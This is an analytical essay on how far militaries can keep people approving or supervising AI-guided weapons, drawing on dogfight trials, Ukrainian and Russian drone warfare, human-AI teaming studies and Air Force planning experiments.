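The software that JCN 1/18 described beat pilots only in simulation. In 2023 the US Air Force flew a modified F-16 under AI control against an F-16 with a human pilot. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, a speed that covers that distance in about 1.1 seconds. Safety pilots aboard the AI-controlled aircraft could take over, but the Pentagon's research agency said they never had to during the dogfights.

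Nobody could approve each turn or burst of gunfire at that pace, but the decision to fight comes earlier. Two aircraft that start 60 kilometres apart and close at 600 metres a second take 100 seconds to meet. A person who needs 10 seconds to authorise the fight uses a tenth of that time, but 10 seconds is several times longer than the closest pass.

During the approach, identifying the other aircraft may take longer than deciding what to do about it, especially if it could be an airliner. Fuel and missiles also limit how long either side can fight. A machine that manoeuvres faster gains nothing if a long-range missile destroys it before the two aircraft get close.

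### Strike drones and jammed links

Autonomy can also spread because a person's instructions do not reach the machine. In Ukraine, this has been a stronger cause than slow human decisions. Pilots fly most small attack drones using live video from an onboard camera, and they lose control when the signal fails.

CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews, describes terminal guidance, software that takes over a drone's final approach after the pilot has chosen a target. Drones with it hit around 70 to 80% of the time, compared with 10 to 20% without it, and units could use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures are consistent, since dividing 1 by the hit rate gives an average of 5 to 10 drones per hit without terminal guidance and fewer than 1.5 with it.

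The improvement from terminal guidance is smaller when compared with good pilots, who succeed 30 to 50% of the time without it. The figures also come from interviews rather than a controlled trial, so guided drones may have had easier targets. Even so, the gap is large, mostly because of problems with the control link and with flying the drone.

Russian jammers block radio signals within 200 to 300 metres of valuable equipment, just where a drone pilot needs to steer most precisely. Hills and buildings also block the signal, and Ukrainian jamming sometimes disables Ukrainian drones. Even when the link holds, the signal can arrive two or three seconds late. A truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour moves 28 to 42 metres in that time.

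The delay is a problem of speed, but it affects steering more than judgement, because the pilot has already decided to hit the truck. Suppose the signal is jammed and the drone flies the last 250 metres on its own at 25 metres a second. For those 10 seconds it carries out the pilot's decision, but she cannot call off the attack if a bus pulls up beside the truck. She was able to approve the attack but can no longer supervise it. The reverse happens when a warship's officer moves from approving shots to watching them.

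The earlier Pentagon directive barred an uncrewed weapon that had lost its link from picking a new target, but allowed it to continue to one an operator had already selected. Jamming gives designers a reason to let a drone search for a replacement target when the signal fails, which takes a further decision away from the operator.

If bad links are the cause, better links should bring people back. Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable test this, because an enemy cannot jam the cable and the pilot can steer until impact. In May 2025 a drone commander in Ukraine's Azov brigade said that fewer than 5% of his drones used cable. He wanted more, but good suppliers had waiting lists of two or three months. He estimated in Altman's *Inside Ukraine’s Fiber-Optic Drone War* (2025) that at least half of the cable drones reached their targets, compared with a share that could fall to 30% for radio drones.

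According to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026), cable drones made up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard used by September 2026, up from about a fifth. So at short range, a better link has kept pilots flying the drone all the way to the target. The commander's estimate is below the hit rate CSIS reported for terminal guidance, but the two figures come from different interviews and may count success differently.

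Cable limits how far a drone can fly. The Azov commander's unit had flown drones on cable out to 15 kilometres, and he knew of Russian drones with 30 kilometres of cable. The U.S. Army's *Fiber Optic Drones* explains that long cables drag on the drone, tangle and break. Ukraine's newer strike drones fly 30 to 200 kilometres and use AI to home in on their targets with limited human help, according to RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore. War on the Rocks makes a similar case for autonomous weapons in the Indo-Pacific, where American forces may have to fight without reliable communications.

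A satellite link could cover those distances, but only if its owner allows it. In October 2026 President Zelensky said that Starlink terminals in Ukraine lost their connection about two minutes after passing 161 kilometres an hour, while terminals in the European Union did not. Militarnyi's *Signal Lost at 161 km/h* (2026) reports that pilots could therefore no longer use Starlink to fly interceptors against Russia's jet-powered drones. A failed link creates demand for autonomy, but no autonomous replacement was ready in sufficient numbers, so Ukraine had to keep using missiles and crewed aircraft, which were shooting down 55 to 60% of the jet-powered drones.

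### Interceptor drones and scarce pilots

Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 attack drone can reach 500 to 600 kilometres an hour, according to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator*. If radar detects one 50 kilometres away, flying at 550 kilometres an hour, the defenders have about five and a half minutes to stop it. An operator who takes 10 seconds to order an interception uses 3% of that time. Finding a small, fast object against the sky and flying the interceptor to it each take far longer.

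Ukraine's bottleneck is trained interceptor pilots, each of whom handles one engagement at a time, according to DroneXL (2026), a trade site relaying a New York Times report. SkyFall, a Ukrainian manufacturer, has built an interceptor that spots the attacker and follows it after the pilot lets go of the controls, but the pilot still presses a button to order the strike.

*Next-generation interceptors*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes an interceptor system that automates 95% of the process. The operator selects a target and gives the order, and the machine does the rest. UNITED24 Media reports that the operator can also cancel the attack at any moment. The remaining 5% includes the decision to attack, so the percentage is a poor guide to how much control people have given up.

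Once interceptors fly themselves, a force might save few people by also automating the decision to approve each interception. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 200 drones arrive within 10 minutes and the defenders send one interceptor at each. If a pilot has to fly each interceptor for 5 minutes, the defence needs 100 pilots. If the interceptors fly themselves and a person takes 10 seconds to approve each interception, it needs 4 operators. Automating the flying therefore frees 96 people, and automating the approvals too would free only the remaining 4.

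The number of operators needed depends on the picture they see. If each operator needed a full minute to rule out a friendly aircraft, the defence would need 20 operators. If all 200 drones arrived in one minute, it would need 34, even at 10 seconds per drone. DroneXL notes that nobody has publicly explained how the approval step would work in such an attack. SkyFall is already testing interceptors that launch automatically when radar detects a drone.

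The number of interceptors matters too. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* puts their success rate above 60%. At 60%, stopping 200 drones would take about 333 interceptors if every miss is followed by another attempt. According to Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026), some units now report success rates of around 80% against the jet-powered drones. At that rate, stopping 200 would take about 250 interceptors.

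More cable and better radio would do little about the shortage of pilots, since each drone would still need one. The shortage therefore looks like a more lasting reason than jamming to use drones that fly themselves, and a person can still approve each target. Pilots were still flying most of the war's drones in June 2026 (Hunder, 2026, *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*). In March 2025, Breaking Defense published an estimate that Ukraine wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought that year, up from 0.5%.

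### From detection to strike

ASGARD is the British Army's first large attempt to build the digital targeting web described in the Ministry's command concept. British troops tried it in Estonia in May 2025, and the Army says it cut the targeting cycle from hours to minutes. That description is too broad to show how much of the shorter cycle the officer's approval takes.

Drew Cukor, the first director of the US military's Project Maven, said that before such software people spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that in exercises, about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Most of that gain came from automating how information was collected and passed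 on, while people still approved the strikes.

Army leaders want units to make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to hit and which to dismiss, but few forces could act on so many. In Iran the US military used AI to send more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets in 96 hours, according to a sworn statement by the Pentagon's AI chief quoted in Task & Purpose. At 1,000 decisions an hour, staff could have approved all 2,000 targets in two hours, but delivering the weapons took four days. Faster approval would have made little difference unless the force also had more aircraft, more munitions or shorter distances to cover.

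Moving a weapon closer to its target can leave time for a person to check the shot. A cruise missile flying at 250 metres a second needs 67 minutes to travel 1,000 kilometres. A five-minute check adds 7% to that time, which doesn't matter if the target is a bridge. A rocket launcher that drives away after 10 minutes will be gone before the missile arrives, however quickly someone approves the shot. But if a gun is close enough for its shell to arrive in 90 seconds, and passing on the sighting takes 2 minutes, a five-minute check brings the total to eight and a half minutes, and the shell lands before the launcher leaves.

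Legal and political review may take longer than any of this. Staff have to remove unlawful targets from the list, and a government may itself want to approve a strike near a border or a leader's home. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026) recommends clear rules for human control of automated targeting and training commanders for decentralised decisions. Letting a local commander approve a strike avoids the wait for headquarters without handing the decision to a machine.

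### Campaign planning

American air commanders plan most daily flights on a 72-hour cycle. *Beyond Targeting*, a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that AI could shorten it. The study found that the main obstacle is access to data, much of which sits in individual units' slides and spreadsheets. Removing the commander's decision would not make that data easier to access.

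Software can already draft parts of a plan much faster than staff can. In a US Air Force experiment with British and Canadian operators, people took around 19 minutes to work out possible courses of action, such as routes for a bomber and its supporting aircraft, while AI took less than one (Henley, 2026, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*). Saving 18 minutes shortens a 72-hour cycle by 0.4%. The time saved matters far more if the enemy has just destroyed a refuelling aircraft and the bomber is already in the air, but even then it gives the commander 18 more minutes to choose.

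Having more options can also slow a commander's decision. Henley (2025) reported that in an earlier experiment in the series, machines answered in less than ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as teams of people. At that ratio, a machine would produce 90 plans where a staff would produce three, and a commander who gave each plan one minute would need an hour and a half. Software could filter the options first, but that carries the risk JCN 1/18 warned about.

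### Which kinds of control fit

The table lists the closest human control that each activity usually leaves time for, from approval down to limits set in advance.

| Activity | Closest human control that fits | What else limits the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign planning | Approval of each plan | Access to data, political decisions |
| Strikes on fixed sites | Approval of each target | Aircraft, munitions, travel time, legal review |
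| Strikes on mobile launchers | Approval of each target, if a weapon is close enough | Sensors, travel time |
| Interceptor drones | Approval of each target, except perhaps in a sudden mass attack; supervision while the link holds | Radar coverage, number of interceptors |
| Short-range strike drones | Approval of each target; supervision until impact only if the link holds | Jamming, cable length, pilots |
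| Stopping a network intruder | Approval at average speeds; only advance limits against the fastest | Noticing the intrusion |
| Ship defence against one slow missile | Approval of each shot | Radar horizon, interceptor speed |
| Ship defence against fast or massed missiles | Only advance limits for most shots; supervision between waves | Radar horizon, interceptor speed, ammunition |
| Close air combat | Approval of the fight; only advance limits for each manoeuvre and gun shot | Identification, fuel, missiles |

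## Whether adding a person still improves machine performance

Even with time to approve an attack, a person improves the force only if the team makes better decisions than the machine would have made alone. The UK Ministry of Defence's main evidence that teams do better is a chess tournament held in 2005. The ministry's JCN 1/18 uses the tournament to warn against reading too much into defeats like that of the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997.

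### Two amateurs with three computers

The organisers allowed any combination of people and computers. Several grandmasters were among the 48 entrants, according to *Human Machine Teaming Theme and Variations* (2019), a set of slides from the American software company Galois. The winners were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two club players from New Hampshire rated 1685 and 1398. They ran four commercial chess programs on three ordinary computers. In the final they beat a grandmaster, his strong human colleague and their computers 2.5–1.5, as ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reported at the time. They also finished ahead of Hydra, a specialised chess machine.

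Chess ratings show why this impressed people. A player whose opponent is rated D points higher can expect to score, per game,

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D ÷ 400)).

Some of the grandmasters were rated about 1,000 points higher than the amateurs, who without computers could have expected to score about one point every 300 games against them. Some observers suspected that a top grandmaster was secretly helping the amateurs. The amateurs credited their win to their method for deciding when to trust the computer and when to trust themselves. Kasparov concluded that weak players with a good process could beat both a strong computer and strong players with a worse process.

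The result is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Cramton and Stephen won the four-game final by one point. They also compared suggestions from several programs, a job software could partly do, so the result does not separate their own contribution from the benefit of running more than one program.

### When people stopped adding strength

Human-computer chess began in 1998, when Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match using computers. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but access to the same machines removed most of his advantage, and the match ended 3–3.

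*The Rise and Fall*, a history of the game on a personal website, counts eight tournaments in the series that Cramton and Stephen won, the last in 2008.

Chess computers kept improving. In 2006, Deep Fritz, a program that anyone could buy, beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2. Human-machine teams were still competitive with unaided programs in 2014, when teams won 53 games and programs won 42 in a tournament open to both, although those totals depend partly on how many games each side played.

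In December 2017 DeepMind announced that AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess only by playing itself, had beaten the leading program, Stockfish, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. Critics objected that Stockfish's settings had put it at a disadvantage, but later programs adopted similar methods and became even stronger. A person who overrules one of these programs at normal playing speeds now usually makes its play worse. People may still add a little in correspondence chess, where they can spend days directing several programs on a single move, but top players there draw nearly all their games.

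The UK Ministry of Defence opened the chapter with the 2005 tournament and noted in a footnote that AlphaZero had reached the highest level in four hours. It did not discuss what this meant for its main example.

People therefore remained useful for at least 17 years after a machine first beat the world champion in a match. A machine can be better than any person while a person still improves it, because the two make different mistakes. The difficulty is that the person has to become more selective as the machine improves. Let a be the share of decisions the machine gets right, d the share of its errors that a person corrects, and f the share of its correct decisions that the person spoils. The person raises accuracy only if

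d × (1 − a) > f × a.

The table shows what this requires of someone who corrects half the machine's errors.

| Machine's accuracy | Errors in 1,000 decisions | Errors the person corrects | Largest share of correct decisions the person can spoil before accuracy falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 400 | 200 | 33% |
| 90% | 100 | 50 | 5.6% |
| 97% | 30 | 15 | 1.5% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05% |

This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose that among 1,000 recommendations a reviewer stops two strikes on civilians but also blocks 20 valid attacks. She lowers accuracy but is still worth having if a strike on civilians does more than ten times the harm of a blocked valid attack.

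### What chess leaves out

Chess players see the whole board, play by fixed rules, and agree on what counts as winning. A program can easily replay the game millions of times. A military commander may not know where the enemy is or what weapons it has, cannot rehearse the war, and may serve a government that is still arguing about its aims.

Hidden information alone has not kept people ahead of machines. In 2017 the program Libratus beat four leading professionals at two-player poker, where players hide their cards from each other. The UK Ministry of Defence noted in 2018 that DeepMind was training AI on StarCraft II, a war game in which players cannot see most of the map. By October 2019 DeepMind's program ranked above 99.8% of the game's active human players.

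Poker and StarCraft have fixed rules and an agreed way to score the result, so they offer little guidance on fighting an enemy who invents a new weapon. They also cannot test the choice between aims, where Goldfarb and Lindsay expect human judgement to matter most.

### The 2024 meta-analysis and what followed

Evidence from outside games is broader. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour*) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

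On average, human-AI teams did worse than the better of the two partners working alone. The effect was −0.23 in Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the results. If results follow a bell curve, the average team performs at about the 41st percentile of the better partner working alone. Teams did outperform people working alone, so people benefited from AI even where adding them did not improve the AI's performance.

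The average combines gains and losses. When people outperformed the AI, adding the AI improved their results, with an effect size of 0.46. When the AI outperformed people, adding people worsened its results, with an effect size of 0.54. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In another, on classifying pictures of birds, the AI also scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the two together 90%. The AI was equally accurate in both experiments, so the difference came from what people could add.

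Clark (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, concludes that people who are poor at a task also supervise it poorly. They accept bad advice, partly through automation bias, and overrule good advice. This is a serious problem for any rule that gives a person the final decision, although weak performers can sometimes recognise an answer they could not have produced.

The search for studies covered January 2020 to June 2023, so it found almost none that used the general-purpose models that followed. As models improve, AI alone will outperform people on more tasks, and if the pattern in these studies holds, human involvement should then be harmful more often. MIT Sloan notes that human-AI combinations did better at creating content than at making decisions, so having an officer draft a plan with AI may work better than having the officer approve one.

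In a later study, groups combining people and AI made more accurate medical diagnoses than groups of either alone. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes the study, which covered more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Combining the two helped because people and AI tended to make different errors, which cancelled out when the researchers combined their answers.

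If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the vote is still right only 80% of the time. This effect supports human involvement only while people's errors differ from the machine's in ways that another machine's would not. The example also assumes that several opinions are pooled, which fits an intelligence assessment better than a single officer who has 20 seconds to decide on a veto.

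Military personnel and machines may not yet work together closely enough to fully test whether adding a person improves machine performance. *Give us a hand, mate!* (Patel, Boardman and colleagues, 2025), a review of British and American research, finds that people and machines typically work alongside each other on separate functions, within predictable processes. More adaptive teams might do better, but this is still a prediction.

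### AlphaDogfight and the flights that followed

In August 2020, a program from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated close combat at the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The program was given its opponent's exact position, the gun was the only weapon, and the program often won with head-on attacks that safety rules forbid in training. Those conditions favoured the machine, but the result still gives little reason to think a pilot's manual corrections would have helped.

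The live dogfights of 2023 tested whether software could fly a real aircraft near another one without breaking safety rules, which the simulator could not test. The programme's officials did not publish who won. Frank Kendall, who rode in the aircraft in May 2024, described its contest with an experienced pilot as roughly even.

In longer-range exercises in 2025, the Swedish company Saab let an AI agent fly a Gripen E fighter and signal to the pilot when to fire. This division of work resembles how an air force might use such software in war. But neither the American nor the Swedish flights produced a published comparison between the agent acting alone and the same agent with a pilot in charge of the weapons.

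Adding a pilot can also prevent the machine from contributing. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that in earlier DARPA tests of AI assistants for fighter cockpits, one pilot switched off the tool before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him.

### The US Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has since tested AI in the slower work of battle management. Its DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) began in Las Vegas in April 2025. Each lasted about two weeks, during which software developers watched military crews at work and built tools for them.

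To show that a person helps, a trial has to compare three groups: people alone, the machine alone and the team. The person's contribution is the difference between the team and the machine alone, because comparing the team with people alone measures only what the machine contributes.

The second experiment, in July 2025, asked crews to choose the best available weapon for a target. The final demonstrations compared people working with and without the software, and Henley describes no group in which the software worked alone. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The software was about as accurate as people, although only 70% of one tool's recommendations were valid, and the tool needed an adjustment to pass 90%.

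Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team running the experiments, told The War Zone that people took about 16 minutes and the software was far faster, but some of its options would not have worked. For example, it proposed an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. He expected people to keep checking such options for the foreseeable future. He also said that a two-week sprint had left too little time to build in safeguards, so engineers might be able to remove this particular need for a person by correcting the software.

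The third experiment, in September 2025, gave a clearer comparison between people and machines. Each had to plan courses of action, such as how to protect a disabled ship. The software was faster, and according to Henley, the best software's plans were viable 97% of the time, compared with 48% for people's plans.

The gap exaggerates the software's advantage. The 97% is for the best of six companies' tools, whereas the 48% is for the people's plans in general. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the organisers deliberately put people under stress and gave them an hour to solve unfamiliar problems. One participant had only two years' training. The company behind the best tool had also cleaned up the briefing documents so that its software could read them, human work that the score leaves out.

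Henley reports that the simulation could not fully represent weather, so people added its effects by hand. The 97% figure therefore does not show that software had overcome the kind of mistake it made with the infrared weapon.

Neither article on the third experiment gives a score for officers who reviewed the software's plans. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, found that some outputs were about "80% solutions" and a good starting point. Her experience suggests that people improved some plans, but it does not show whether they made others worse. Because the software was already 97% accurate, making even a few plans worse could outweigh the improvements.

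The missing test would be simple but would need many plans. Suppose review by officers raised the share of viable plans from 97% to 98.5%, halving the errors. A trial comparing separate groups of reviewed and unreviewed plans would need about 1,500 plans in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. At one minute per plan, officers would spend 25 hours reviewing.

In May 2026 the Air Force combined several AI tools in a larger trial, and its director reported a "significant acceleration in decision-making speed" while analysis was still under way (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*). A later experiment put a Space Force officer in charge of a mixed crew. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports researchers' view that a well-designed team can free an operator's attention. Lower workload helps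 the operator and could improve her decisions, but it is not evidence that the software needs her.

### Context and consistency in late 2026

The strongest reason to expect people to keep improving machine performance has been their grasp of context. In 2018 the UK Ministry of Defence wrote that people understood context better than machines and were likely to do so "for a long time". It expected jobs that combine judgement with physical versatility in cluttered places to be the last to be automated. Its example was a soldier in an urban assault who must tell a combatant from a child who has picked up a gun.

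Machines have improved more at handling some kinds of context than others, and the 2018 claim no longer holds for context that is written down. In the third DASH experiment, both sides received about 20 pages on the commander's intent, missiles and jammers. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, told Breaking Defense that people forgot or misremembered parts of it under pressure, while the best software retained everything.

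Interpreting a scene is harder for machines. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but they averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants of a question. The best reached 92.4%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text.

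All five could solve every group of related questions given four tries, so they had the ability but did not apply it reliably. For a weapon, reliability matters more than the best score. If an attack depends on 20 independent judgements, each with a 97% chance of being right, all 20 will be right only 54% of the time.

The test probably overstates how often models fail at everyday tasks, because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong. *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of visual tasks that people find easy, likewise removed questions that models had mastered. Both tests are better at showing that a weakness exists than at measuring how common it is. They also test general-purpose models, while a weapon may carry a specialised one trained on military images.

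People are also inconsistent. The Ministry acknowledged that they tire and lose concentration, and an officer might judge the same picture differently at the end of a night shift. A fair comparison would test soldiers and models repeatedly on the same scenes.

The most durable part of the argument from context is that people know things nobody has entered into the system. An officer may know that a village holds its market on Thursdays, or have seen that the sky is overcast. Her knowledge helps until someone gives the machine the same information, which could happen soon for the weather.

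### Where a person adds, subtracts or is untested

In close air combat, a person at the controls probably makes performance worse. The published results do not compare performance with and without a pilot who only authorises the fight and the use of weapons, so whether such a pilot helps is untested.

Under the conditions the Air Force tested, software now produces better first drafts of plans from a written briefing than officers do. No one has measured how much officers add by reviewing those drafts. Their review probably helps most where the software lacks local knowledge, and least where officers are tired, rushed or less familiar with the problem than the software is.

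People probably still add most when identifying targets in cluttered places. Machines' failures in visual perception support this, as does an enemy's ability to deceive a machine with changes that a person would ignore. But the evidence comes from civilian tests, and a person who sees only the machine's summary of a scene loses much of that advantage. When there are hours to make an intelligence assessment, the medical study is a reason to collect people's opinions separately before showing them the machine's answer, so that their errors stay different. No trial can settle the choice of war aims, because people disagree about what a good answer would be.

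People can remain useful for longer if they review only the cases where the machine is weak. Suppose software is right in 970 of 1,000 decisions, and all 30 errors fall among 100 cases that it flags as doubtful. A person who reviews everything and corrects half the errors does more harm than good if she wrongly changes more than about 1.5% of the correct decisions. If she reviews only the flagged cases, that limit rises to about 21% of the correct decisions among them, and she has ten times as long for each case. The arrangement fails if the software is confidently wrong, as it was about the panda, because she never sees those errors.

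## Whether rivals are handing more decisions to machines

The case for full delegation depends on the assumption that at least one capable rival will delegate first. Official doctrine is the easiest evidence to find but the least reliable, because a government can announce swarms that it never fields. Weapons in service are better evidence, though an operator may still command a drone that can choose its own targets. Combat shows what a force has delegated, but outsiders mostly learn about it from wreckage and the accounts of the side under attack.

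### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, killing three people. On 24 August the New York Times reported that AI had guided the drone outside its operators' control, citing Ukrainian officials, drone experts and investigators who had examined wreckage.

Operators sent the drone to a particular petrol station and left its software to choose the target there, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Its developers had reportedly trained the software to recognise propane tanks, but the drone failed to get round a nearby building and never reached them. It hit a wall and scattered shrapnel, according to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026). Moffett's *Faster,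 not wiser* (2026) says the victims had been running for shelter.

People therefore chose the petrol station, and the machine was meant to choose the object within it. This was delegation, since nobody approved the final target or could call off the attack. But the failure was in the flying, and a pilot with live video might have steered round the building. A much simpler drone on a fixed course could have hit the same wall. The strike is better evidence that Russia gave up the power to intervene than of how well its software selects targets.

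The evidence that nobody was steering the drones is mostly physical. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that they carried cameras but no antennas, and that about six flew together without transmitting radio signals. Investigators found that such drones contained Jetson Orin modules, small computers that the American company Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials said that the module from the Zaporizhzhia drone was unencrypted, so experts could read its stored images of the terrain and the code for the kinds of target it was to attack.

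That code shows what the drone could recognise, but not what it had selected when it hit the wall. Officials showed the reporters the wreckage of two AI-equipped drones, but the wreckage of the one that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Ukraine supplied most of the evidence, and it benefits from publicity about Western chips in Russian weapons. Some details also differ between accounts. Halyna Shpodareva's *До двох зросла кількість загиблих внаслідок удару Росії по АЗС у Запоріжжі* (2026), a Ukrainian news report from the day of the attack, quotes the regional governor as saying that the drone hit the station's grounds, and reports two dead and nine injured.

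Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe the three deaths were the first Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS more cautiously called it the first documented case in which an autonomous Russian drone killed civilians. Earlier cases may have gone undocumented because they left no usable wreckage.

Russia's use of AI-controlled drones extends beyond this strike. Three days earlier, *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reported that Russia was using AI-controlled versions of its cheap Molniya drone in Zaporizhzhia in large numbers. It warned that conventional drone detectors might give no early warning of them. Ukraine dates the Russian tests over the city to May. That month, Russian forces used another AI-driven drone, the V2U, against petrol stations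 in Kharkiv, according to *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (Gwara Media, 2026).

### What Russia announces and what it flies

Russian strategy gives AI high priority. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* traces this from a 2024 presidential decree to Vladimir Putin's order that the next ten-year armament programme integrate AI on a large scale. A draft AI law published in March 2026 exempts defence. But Russia could put more AI in its weapons and still require a person to approve attacks. The armament programme might address that, but it is classified.

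Russian manufacturers have also promised more than they delivered. From 2021 the drone maker Kronshtadt promoted a large uncrewed aircraft that would command a swarm of up to ten smaller ones. CSIS found no evidence that any such swarm has entered service, and Ukrainian soldiers did not report any to its researchers. By August 2025, industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

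The AI that Russia uses most widely only guides a drone to a target that an operator has chosen. The standard Molniya has this kind of terminal guidance, which is similar to that on Ukrainian drones. In September 2025, Russia launched about 2,200 drones of one Molniya model and about 400 Lancets, a more expensive attack drone. ZALA Aero, which makes the Lancet, says it has hit fast-moving Ukrainian sea drones. Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of one such attack told CSIS that a human pilot appeared to have flown the final approach.

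CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, which searches for targets with image-recognition software. The V2Us that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 contained mobile-phone modems, which could have carried an operator's commands, but those recovered that October and November had no modem or other external link. Six or seven V2Us can fly in formation, and CSIS infers that they may do so by recognising markings painted on one another's wings.

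In one reported case from May 2025, seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. CSIS takes this as evidence that the drones decided as a group. But the attack came before anyone had recovered a V2U without a modem, so someone may have redirected these drones over a modem link.

Accounts conflict on whether Russia's larger drones already find targets on their own. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* describes the Geran-4 as finding and striking targets on its own. Yet in September 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to President Zelensky, said in an interview that it was only a "question of time" before Russia's Shahed drones, the family that includes the Geran, used AI to identify targets. Frontliner also dates the first Shahed with an AI module to June 2025, but that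 drone also carried a radio control system.

Russia lets some small drones choose their own targets, probably on a growing scale, but an operator still chose the target in most of the AI-assisted attacks for which there is good evidence. The V2U drone's design is largely a response to jamming, so although Russia has delegated some decisions to machines, as the transitional argument predicts, it did not do so mainly because human decisions were too slow.

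### Ukraine's own tests

Ukraine may have been the first to delegate an attack on people to machines. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, described a test held about two years earlier near the town of Chasiv Yar. Ten small drones cut their communications, entered what he called "Terminator mode", and searched for targets with no person approving the attacks. Small Wars Journal reports that they killed two Russian soldiers.

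Kyiv has not confirmed the test and is unlikely to, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Kokhanovskyy has a commercial interest in the technology and wants Ukraine to relax its rules. He is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones that would need a person only at the last step.

Ukraine bans fully autonomous final-stage targeting of people, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*, but officials have discussed loosening the ban with defence companies. An academic quoted in the article inferred that the 2024 attack must have shown the military value of keeping people in the loop. The test was reportedly a one-off, which is consistent with that inference, but the ban would also explain why nobody repeated it.

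Ukraine's armed forces are testing AI that selects its own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea, the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov told the New York Times. There are no reports of deaths from those attacks. Wider use of such systems would put Ukraine in the same position as Russia, whose rules require human involvement in some attacks even though it has weapons that can operate without it.

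### China's forecasts and the Party's control

Chinese officers write about "intelligentised" war, in which sensors, headquarters and weapons all use AI. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as on the horizon. *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), Elsa Kania's report for the Center for a New American Security, takes its title from some Chinese officers' term for an idea close to hyperwar. It also quotes a Chinese general who expected the highest form of intelligence to be a human-machine hybrid. These writings show that Chinese officers take the argument from speed seriously, but the writings are forecasts and do not authorise anyone to delegate decisions to machines.

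Given its institutions, the Chinese army may use AI to tighten senior commanders' control, as Kaushal and colleagues expect. The army serves the Communist Party, and in most units a political officer shares authority with the commander. The Party's leaders have reason to doubt their officers' loyalty and skill. In 2024 the Party expelled two former defence ministers for corruption, and the military press has for years complained of commanders who cannot judge a situation or make operational decisions.

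The same distrust could instead lead China to hand more decisions to machines. A leader who thinks junior officers make bad decisions might prefer software that applies rules approved in Beijing, which would reduce a captain's discretion without reducing the Party's.

China's diplomatic position allows it to hand more decisions to machines. In 2018 it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its definition covered only weapons that nobody could stop once they had started and that could learn to exceed human expectations. A drone with a working off switch would fall outside that definition even if it chose every target itself.

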